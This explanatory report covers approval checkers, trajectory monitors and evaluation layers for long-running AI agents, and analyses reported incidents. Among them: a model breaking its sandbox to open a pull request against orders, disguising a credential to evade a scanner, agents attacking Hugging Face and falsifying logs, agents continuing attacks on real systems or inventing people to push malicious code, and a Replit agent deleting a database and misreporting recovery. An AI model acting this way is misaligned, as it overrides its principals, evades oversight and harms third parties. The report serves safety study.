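The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and missed about 10%. Auto mode missed 17% of the real cases in Anthropic's test, but this doesn't show that the reviewer is better, because synthetic cases may be easier to recognise. Auto mode itself missed only 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data. The reviewer refused 99.3% of prompt injection attempts aimed at stealing secrets, uploading data or running an attacker's code. That fell to 90.2% when the test also covered deleting and altering data. Trębacz and colleagues say the additional misses were mostly actions that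 weren't serious enough to refuse.

These rates cover only the actions the reviewer receives. The sandbox prevents the rest from affecting other systems, but not from damaging the project. An agent could overwrite a week of unsaved work without asking to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the reviewer wouldn't protect against a model deliberately hiding its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless.

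### Showing the checker what a command does

Commands whose text doesn't show their effects are a problem for both automated checkers and people. For example, "make clean" is the standard command for deleting old build files, but in some projects it may also delete the source code. A checker that reads only the command has to give the same answer in every project.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called CAPER, which runs an agent's command before deciding whether to allow it. CAPER saves a copy of the agent's sandbox, then runs the command in the sandbox with the network turned off. It records what happens and condenses the record into a short report of the files changed, the secrets read and the connections attempted. A separate model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves the command, the changes stay; if not, CAPER restores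 the saved copy and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested CAPER on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 tasks in which an ordinary development request can lead to harm, such as deleting data or exposing a password. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks in which the requested command runs a tool that also damages the user's files. Each dangerous task has a harmless counterpart with the same request and command but a safe version of the tool, so a checker can't do well on both by being strict or lenient with everything.

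| System | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | none |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and CAPER inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and the same checker model. The results suggest that auto mode's design leaves out information a checker needs. They don't measure auto mode as Anthropic supplies it, because the checker was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash.

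A further experiment measured how much the report of a command's observed effects contributes. Given only the conversation and the command, CAPER's checker blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. Adding the report reduced these figures to 1.0% and 7.8%. When a model predicted the effects from the files instead of observing them, harm fell to 3.9%, but the checker still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, so only the observed effects reduced unnecessary blocking.

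Who reads the report of a command's effects also matters. YoloFS, an earlier system included in the comparison, shows these effects to the agent that ran the command and relies on that agent to undo any damage. On YoloFS-Ext, 35.3% of the system's 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm. The agent never undid anything in 36 of the 102 tasks, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm.

CAPER's trial run adds only about half a second to each allowed command, and the checker takes about three seconds to decide, roughly as long as it takes without the report. But on SABER, the agent safely completed fewer tasks with CAPER (48.6%) than with no approval (57.4%), partly because it declined or stopped to ask more often.

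CAPER can undo many local actions by restoring the saved copy, which reduces the loss in the earlier calculation of when to ask. It can't undo an email or a payment, and a command that needs a live network may fail in the trial run. A tool may also behave differently the next time it runs. Wu and colleagues ran each task once and didn't test CAPER against an attacker who knew how it works.

CAPER might not do well on AmPermBench either. It reports what a command changed, but the checker still has to decide whether the user authorised that change. It also covers only shell commands, so direct edits to project files would bypass it, as they bypass auto mode's checker.

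### Learning when a user wants to be asked

Auto mode, auto-review and CAPER all try to identify dangerous actions. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) considers how often a particular user wants the agent to consult them. In its survey of 21 software engineers, 11 preferred to be consulted at important milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

Hedwig is a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks for approval. It records what the user approves, refuses and corrects to train a small statistical model. The model scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect and how often the user has refused similar actions. In a demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 went ahead, those from 0.20 to 0.90 went ahead but appeared in a list for the user to check later, and those below 0.20 required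 approval. Users can also set fixed rules, such as never changing the settings of a live system, which apply regardless of the model's score.

The researchers tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 changes in total. They trained it on invented decisions by a cautious developer and a permissive one. For comparison, they gave Claude Code written instructions describing each developer's preferences. A separate model judged that the cautious developer would want to be asked to approve four of the 11 changes, and the permissive developer none.

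| | Cautious: times asked | Cautious: necessary questions asked | Permissive: times asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 |
| Claude Code with written instructions | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |

Hedwig asked every necessary question but also some unnecessary ones. Claude Code asked no unnecessary questions, but it didn't ask about two changes that its instructions required it to raise. The comparison is more a demonstration than a test, since it covers one run of each condition and no real users. Hedwig also started with a history of decisions that Claude Code didn't have.

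A more basic problem with learning from approvals is that users may approve actions out of habit. Hedwig takes approval of at least 90% of actions as a sign that a user wants fewer questions. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a typical user would pass that threshold whether or not they read the prompts. The agent could then ask less because the user had stopped paying attention. Hedwig also records how carefully a user reviews changes, which might help it tell trust from habit, but Shukla and colleagues haven't tested this with people. A stricter version could wait until the user had caught a few planted errors before asking less often.

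## Incidents reported by developers and evaluators

Researchers who test an automated check have to choose the dangerous actions in advance, so their tests reveal little about failures nobody has thought of. Some of those failures appear only when people use an agent for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes one such case, in which the company gave limited internal access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model did things that OpenAI's tests hadn't covered, so the company withdrew it, added safeguards and then restored some access.

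### What the model achieved

About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a set of n points on a flat surface. With four points, the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and squashing the square until one diagonal is also one unit long gives five. With many points, the number of pairs in a suitably scaled square grid grows only slightly faster than n.

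Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. A disproof needs only one value of ε for which larger and larger sets of points exceed that limit.

The conjecture had been unresolved for 80 years, so nobody could tell the model which approach would work. A model is of little use on a problem like this unless it persists after a few failed attempts, but that persistence becomes a risk when the obstacle is a safety limit.

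### How it went beyond its instructions

In an internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which are to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, where anyone can read them.

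The sandbox blocked access to outside sites, so the model should not have been able to open the pull request. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and opened the pull request. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other entrants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The disclosure did no obvious harm and helped the contest, but OpenAI couldn't take it back. If the model had published a customer's data instead, closing the request would have been just as ineffective.

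The model gave the contest's instructions, which it found during the task, priority over an order from the people it was working for. The effect was similar to that of a prompt injection attack, although nobody had planted the instructions to mislead the model.

In another case, the model had to solve a problem for which other systems had already submitted private solutions. It tried to recover those solutions from the system that ran the evaluation. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt, so the model disguised the credential. It said in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

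### Why checks on single actions missed it

The scanner worked the first time but missed the credential once it was disguised, because it only looks for recognisable credentials in individual actions. According to OpenAI, each step in a long run can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. Action-level approval by a person or a second model has the same weakness if the reviewer judges each step without considering what the steps are for.

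A check's miss rate, if measured on unrelated actions, may also be much too low for a persistent agent that learns from each refusal. In the earlier example of an agent that tries 20 ways past a check, every attempt had the same chance of success. But this model used the refusal to work out what the scanner was looking for, so its next attempt was more likely to succeed than its first.

A monitor that reads the whole run can also look for evasion in what an agent does after a safeguard blocks it. If the agent tries the same thing again in a form the safeguard is less likely to recognise, that is good evidence of evasion, even if the new action looks harmless.

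The model's comments were also strong evidence against it. Claude Code's auto mode withholds an agent's explanations from its checker, but in this case they would have revealed what the model was doing. A monitor could treat such comments as grounds for suspicion without accepting them as excuses, but this would work only as long as models write down what they are doing.

The length of the runs helps explain why OpenAI's pre-deployment tests missed the behaviour. The company says evaluations designed for shorter tasks may not reveal it. For instance, a test of the NanoGPT task that ended after 30 minutes would have shown only that the agent failed to reach GitHub.

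### What OpenAI changed

After these incidents, OpenAI paused internal access and, as a first step, turned the failures into new evaluations. Each evaluation recreates the situation in which the model misbehaved, with the same goal and the same restriction, and shows whether a revised model misbehaves again. OpenAI found that improving a model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in actual use. The finding is important because a safety test is of little use if its results don't carry over to real work, but OpenAI gives no figures to support it.

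Tests based on past incidents can't reveal a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. A model may also learn to avoid the situations in the tests without becoming more careful in general. Developers can check for this by keeping some incidents out of training and using them only for the final test, much as Apollo Research withheld a separate set of attacks from Anthropic.

OpenAI also changed how it trained the model, after finding that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs and that training them to remember kept them within their limits for longer. That should help when an agent loses track of an early instruction, such as to leave the billing records alone. It would have done little about the disguised credential, because the model was clearly aware of the scanner.

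The third change was a trajectory monitor, which looks for signs that the model is getting around a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. When the monitor pauses a session, the user reviews what happened and can let the run continue if it was a false alarm.

Such a monitor works best on failures that develop slowly. In the NanoGPT case, the agent spent an hour probing before anything became public, which would have given the monitor time to pause the run. An agent that deletes a database with a single command gives no warning, so a monitor can't replace a check before an irreversible action.

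Longer runs also give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it reviews the trajectory after every ten tool calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless reviews. A harmless run of 240 calls has a 21% chance of at least one false pause, and a run ten times as long has a 91% chance. After any pause, the user decides whether the agent resumes, and if the agent is cheating, the user may want the result it is cheating to get.

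Finally, OpenAI made it easier for users to see both the agent's actions and the monitor's interventions in a long session. It doesn't report whether this helps them catch more mistakes. The new interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested didn't help people catch more, although it was for reviewing finished runs.

### Replaying the failures

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. The company doesn't say how many situations it replayed, how many misaligned actions the model took or how many the safeguards caught.

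A replay also doesn't repeat the original run exactly. The model's choices involve some randomness, and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every environment perfectly, so it warns that the model may not attempt the same misaligned action again. If nothing goes wrong in a replay, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have attempted the action.

Suppose OpenAI replayed 20 cases, the model misbehaved in 12, and the monitor caught 10 of those 12. The monitor's catch rate would be 83%. The safeguards would look 90% effective if all 20 replays were counted, because that includes the eight in which the model didn't misbehave. With only 12 cases of misbehavior, the monitor's true miss rate could be between 2% and 48%. Running each case many times, with and without the safeguards, would separate the monitor's effect from chance.

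OpenAI gives three examples of the low-severity actions that the safeguards missed:

- The model needed a project-management tool and started a second agent with its approval checks turned off, although it could have used the tool with them on.
- After noticing that a machine it had been using was gone, it connected to other live machines belonging to the same user. It also tried to reach some that belonged to other employees, without a good reason, and failed.
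- When its commands kept hanging, it issued one that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect.

In the last two cases, the outcome was mild partly because the attempt failed. The last command could have ended hours of somebody's computation if it had worked. A developer deciding how sensitive to make a monitor should therefore grade an action by what it could have done as well as by what happened.

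### Restored access

OpenAI then restored limited internal access. By July 20 the model had been back in use for several weeks, and the company had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, so it's hard to judge how reassuring this is. Even 300 independent runs without a serious failure would be consistent with a failure rate of one in 100. OpenAI may also have missed some failures, since it presumably relied on the new monitor to find many of them.

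The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has been tuning it to interrupt less often. The company says it is doing this without weakening the safeguards, but it publishes neither a false-positive rate nor a miss rate, so nobody outside OpenAI can check. Reducing false blocks can increase misses, as the second stage did in auto mode, though a monitor with better information can reduce both kinds of error.

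Limiting the trial to internal use also made the failures easier to contain, because OpenAI could watch its staff's sessions and withdraw the model from all of them at once. Customers would connect a public model to systems that OpenAI can't see or restore.

### Three failures during security tests

Agents also went beyond the limits set for them that summer in cybersecurity tests, which developers often run with some safeguards off to measure a model's full capabilities. OpenAI published an account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, in its *Incident Report*.

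| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Exploit flaws in software to retrieve a hidden "flag" | Break into a fictional company's systems to find a flag | Solve a challenge on a simulated network |
| Limit that failed | A sandbox that was meant to block the internet | A test environment left connected to the internet by mistake | None on internet use, which AISI had allowed |
| Activity began | July 8 (Hugging Face break-in from July 11) | April | July 25 |
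| Organisation found it | July 19 | July 24 | July 28 |

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Some found previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages. They used the service as a message board and to reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had started.

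Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. OpenAI adds in its technical report that agents were more likely to probe the sandbox and join the board the longer they were allowed to work. Agents with impossible tasks would tend to work longer, but OpenAI had also given the agents different allowances for reasoning, so task difficulty may not explain the whole pattern.

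METR read the transcripts and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the flags, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not help them. Early accounts of the agents' aim were incomplete. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets.

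METR's findings also show a weakness in trajectory monitoring, which depends on an accurate record of the run. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contained false records of an agent's actions, though all the cases it saw were small. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Because METR got its transcripts from OpenAI, this statement is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors use a separate log. The transcripts did show the agents preparing to tamper, so a monitor would have had a chance to stop them before they tampered with the records.

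Anthropic's agents were instructed that their environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The agents could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of the environment. They found real companies' systems and treated them as part of the exercise. Under the earlier classification, this began as an honest mistake.

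The three models then behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system and continued anyway, taking credentials and gaining access to several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was on the real internet, rejected it, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description is reasonable for the open connection but less convincing for the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which continued after the mistake had become clear.

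AISI had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI hadn't told its agents to leave outsiders alone because it had assumed their training made this unnecessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. According to the technical paper that Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that the people it was dealing with were real.

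### From an alert to a decision to stop

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to discover the same kind of activity in the test that later caused the attack, but the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the package service on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents reached the internet again the next day.

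Hugging Face itself detected the attack and announced it on July 16, without knowing which model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, the day it published the post on its long-running model. OpenAI has not said in its posts whether that model also took part in the attack. The post's claim that staff had seen no serious circumvention since redeployment may have been true, because OpenAI monitored agents' reasoning in most internal coding work but not in these security tests.

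OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim relies on hindsight, because the company used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this behaviour. An earlier alert also might not have been enough, since staff received an alert on June 27, found the message board and let the run continue.

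Under OpenAI's new rule, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses what happened in June, when responders were unsure and the run continued. OpenAI also requires its more capable models' reasoning to be monitored during training and tests that involve tools, and is training agents to stop safely when a task is impossible. After the attack, it paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, on the latest models it meant to deploy. On August 26, its largest planned run was still on hold while OpenAI used smaller ones to check its safeguards and the models' behaviour.

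AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of July 28, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The agents had been active since July 25, but AISI did not notice sooner because it was not monitoring the evaluation as it ran. It is now adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and will check that tasks can be solved in the intended way.

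Anthropic took the longest to discover its incidents. It began reviewing old transcripts on July 23, after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations, and it plans to monitor transcripts continuously and check its partners' test environments more strictly.

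### Why the counts don't give a failure rate

Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, but the difference is very weak evidence of how dangerous the agents were.

Anthropic's total includes every run it reviewed in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those runs had an open connection and a target that was hard to reach. If only 600 did, the rate under those conditions would be 1%. In AISI's test, by contrast, every agent had internet access and the models' misuse filters were off.

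Nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unsanctioned actions, compared with one of its 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The nine runs weren't independent failures, because an agent had left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from a single agent's sustained activity. AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

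The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly told clients that the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, two in nine days, don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a limit can fail, and its timeline can show where someone might have stopped the incident. To estimate how often the limit fails, researchers would also need to know how many similar runs went well, and to search all the runs equally carefully.

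Published incidents are also a selected group, because developers can report only what they notice and largely decide what to disclose. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could remove non-public information from its report, though METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigation didn't cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and it wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones. With a complete log and the number of runs, researchers would be much closer to estimating how often these incidents occur.

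### A deleted database at Replit

Many companies let coding agents work where they can reach live data, though most will never run a test like ExploitGym, the one behind the Hugging Face attack. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he found that he could.

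The agent had violated an instruction that the software did not enforce. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. Replit began giving applications separate databases for development and live use, so that an agent working on the code could damage only test data. It also worked on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything.

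Separate databases reduce the loss from a bad action but don't make the action less likely. They protect the live data whether the agent is overeager, mistaken or following an attacker's instructions, and they don't require the user to answer more prompts. Someone still has to decide when a change should reach the live database, but they decide once, at the end of the work, instead of for every command.

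## The layers of evaluation for runs of several hours

Separate databases remove one way for an agent to do lasting harm, but an agent that runs for several hours has many others. After its own incidents, OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers must therefore also launch cautiously, monitor closely and be able to pause or roll back. Other developers and researchers have made similar proposals. Together, the proposals describe an evaluation stack, a series of tests and checks that starts before release and continues after the agent has finished. They are better evidence of what practitioners think they need than that the stack works, since few of them include error rates.

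| Layer | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Common failures, and dangers somebody thought to test | Rare and unforeseen failures | Agent time |
| Limited launch | Failures that appear only in real work | Failures that depend on other users or systems | Delay, and risk to the first users |
| Checks during the run | Forbidden actions and gradual evasion | Sudden harm and well-hidden intentions | Computation and false alarms |
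| Review afterwards | Harm that nobody noticed at the time | One-off failures outside the sample | Reviewers' time |
| Outside scrutiny | Mistakes in the developer's own judgement | Whatever outsiders can't see or don't reach | Staff time and confidentiality |

### Why tests before release can't rule out rare failures

Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent causes serious harm in fewer than one in 1,000 eight-hour runs. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so the bound is

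p < 3/n

The developer therefore needs 3,000 clean runs, or 24,000 agent-hours. A hundred agents working in parallel would take ten days. If one run fails, the total rises to about 4,700 runs.

An agent that only just meets the standard, with a true rate of one serious failure in 1,000 runs, will almost certainly fail this test because it has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 clean runs. To have a 90% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about one in 28,000. Yet the standard isn't very demanding, because a company that starts 500 runs a night with an agent that just meets it would still see a serious failure every two nights on average.

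Real tests provide weaker evidence than the formula suggests, because repeated runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. The results also may not carry over to a new model, a new harness or real work. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to make results informative outside the specific settings tested. A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test.

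Tests work much better on a danger that someone can specify. Suppose that in one run in 200, the agent gets stuck on a task while it can see a colleague's password. The developer can recreate that situation, and 15 runs without misuse would show that the agent misuses the password less than one time in five. If the estimate of one in 200 is right, the agent would then cause harm this way in fewer than one in 1,000 runs overall. This is why evaluations based on past incidents are worth building.

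### Safety cases and limited launches

Somebody still has to decide whether the evidence justifies going ahead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used. A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For example, a developer might claim that a training run can't reach the internet, then set out the evidence and assumptions behind that claim. A critic can challenge a particular step of the argument, which is harder to do with a list of passed tests.

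On September 29, 2026, OpenAI proposed working towards safety cases for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines on training models not to cheat, containing them and monitoring them. For instance, developers would use models from the training run to attack the sandbox and find its gaps. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines didn't cover models in use, inside or outside the company.

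In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use and again before public release. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. The model's own alignment matters more as its access widens. This is a real change since September, but OpenAI still decides whether its own safety cases are convincing.

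A limited launch tests that argument on real work. If 200 employees each start three long runs a week, the developer gets 3,000 runs in five weeks. But a run counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If the developer detects only half of all failures, it needs 6,000 runs to support the claim that 3,000 would support with perfect detection. Employees also know the product unusually well, so a clean trial among them is weaker evidence about customers with unfamiliar systems.

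### Checks during the run

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a trajectory monitor with several stages. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators. The investigators examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

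OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI says it won't pass this cost directly to customers. A smaller developer might find the cost harder to absorb.

Monitoring also takes up people's attention. If a company starts 1,000 long runs a night and its monitor wrongly pauses 1% of them, responders get ten false alarms. At 30 minutes each, these take five hours of staff time a night. Anthropic advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from lighter rules, but the experiments on human reviewers support this advice.

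A monitor is useful only if it raises the alarm in time. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors, the monitors sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

A live case from September is better evidence, since OpenAI couldn't tune the monitor to it beforehand. A model in training reached the internet by exploiting a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It has also built a "Control Room" that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

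Even with that response, an agent has time to do damage. If detection takes 15 minutes and responders use the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows them to rule out a false alarm, the agent keeps working for about 45 minutes. The agent that converted the reporting scripts would have made over 200 tool calls in that time.

### Whether monitors can still read a model's reasoning

Monitors depend heavily on what the model writes while it works. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

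OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Long runs rely on monitoring more than short ones do, so this protection may weaken as developers need it most. Training can also make monitoring harder. If an automated grader reads the reasoning and penalises a model for planning to cheat, the model can improve its score by leaving the plan out of its reasoning. In its September guidelines, OpenAI therefore says that automated graders shouldn't see the reasoning.

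On November 30, OpenAI proposed that the industry agree on capability thresholds and require evidence of adequate safeguards before any developer crosses one. The first threshold should focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

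Perplexity has weaknesses as a common standard. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds, and in early December it was not binding on anyone.

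### Review afterwards

Some harmful runs will finish without an alert, so somebody has to review runs that seemed to go well. A company that reads a random 5% of its runs has a 5% chance of reading any particular bad run, but a 64% chance of reading at least one of 20 runs that share a fault. Random audits are therefore better at finding recurring faults than isolated ones. Reviewers can improve their chances by also reading every run in which a check blocked something, but only the random sample can be used to estimate how common faults are across all runs.

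Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) summarise Anthropic's January 2026 guidance on agent evaluations in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. They say it recommends grading with fixed rules in code where possible, a model where necessary and people where the results need further validation. In an audit, code could check whether the agent opened a forbidden folder, a model could judge whether each deletion matched the request, and a person could then check some of the model's verdicts.

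Human review is slow. If reading one trajectory takes half an hour, reading 300 takes 150 hours, and finding no faults in them shows only that fewer than 1% of runs are bad. The audit also depends on an accurate log, which is why OpenAI recommends write-once storage that nobody, including the agent, can edit.

Anthropic urges developers to invest in monitoring after release, because earlier tests can't show how people will use an agent. Anthropic can't link separate API requests into runs, so a company that builds its own agent on the API should keep and audit its own logs rather than assume that Anthropic is checking the whole run.

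### Outside scrutiny

So far, developers have mostly evaluated their own systems. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an outside auditor or evaluator. By December, Anthropic had made an agreement with METR, described in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, and OpenAI had made one with Apollo Research, described in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

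| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October | November |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk team, except for user data, legal matters and model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Publication | METR's own analysis of risks, incidents and practices | Two reports on methods, conclusions and limits |
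| Redaction | Anthropic can request it for information in set categories | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. If Apollo's four months began that day, they will end in mid-March 2027, so December is too early to judge the results.

Apollo will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that no model has attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The fourth claim supports the third, because finding no attempts is reassuring only if an attempt would have been visible.

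thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms of OpenAI's arrangement fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants the group to grow as models become more capable.

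Money and staff relations can also limit evaluators' independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic first named Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay it for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

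CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two employees dismissed by OpenAI said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, evaluators with access to staff will learn less from them if they are afraid to talk.

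Still, a small team with good access can find things that a test of the finished model would miss, such as an alert that responders dismissed. METR can also publish without Anthropic's approval. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that METR may tell the public about redactions, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted details. Readers would then at least know where the evidence has gaps.

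### When every layer misses the same thing

The case for several layers depends on their failing in different ways. Suppose each of five layers misses 20% of harmful runs. If the misses are independent, about one harmful run in 3,000 gets past all five. But if 5% of harmful runs are invisible to every layer, at least one in 20 gets through, and adding a sixth layer of the same kind wouldn't change that.

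Layers can miss the same problems because they rely on the same log, the same written requirements or similar models. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. Bengio and colleagues warn that when AI systems oversee other AI systems, people may struggle to verify the oversight.

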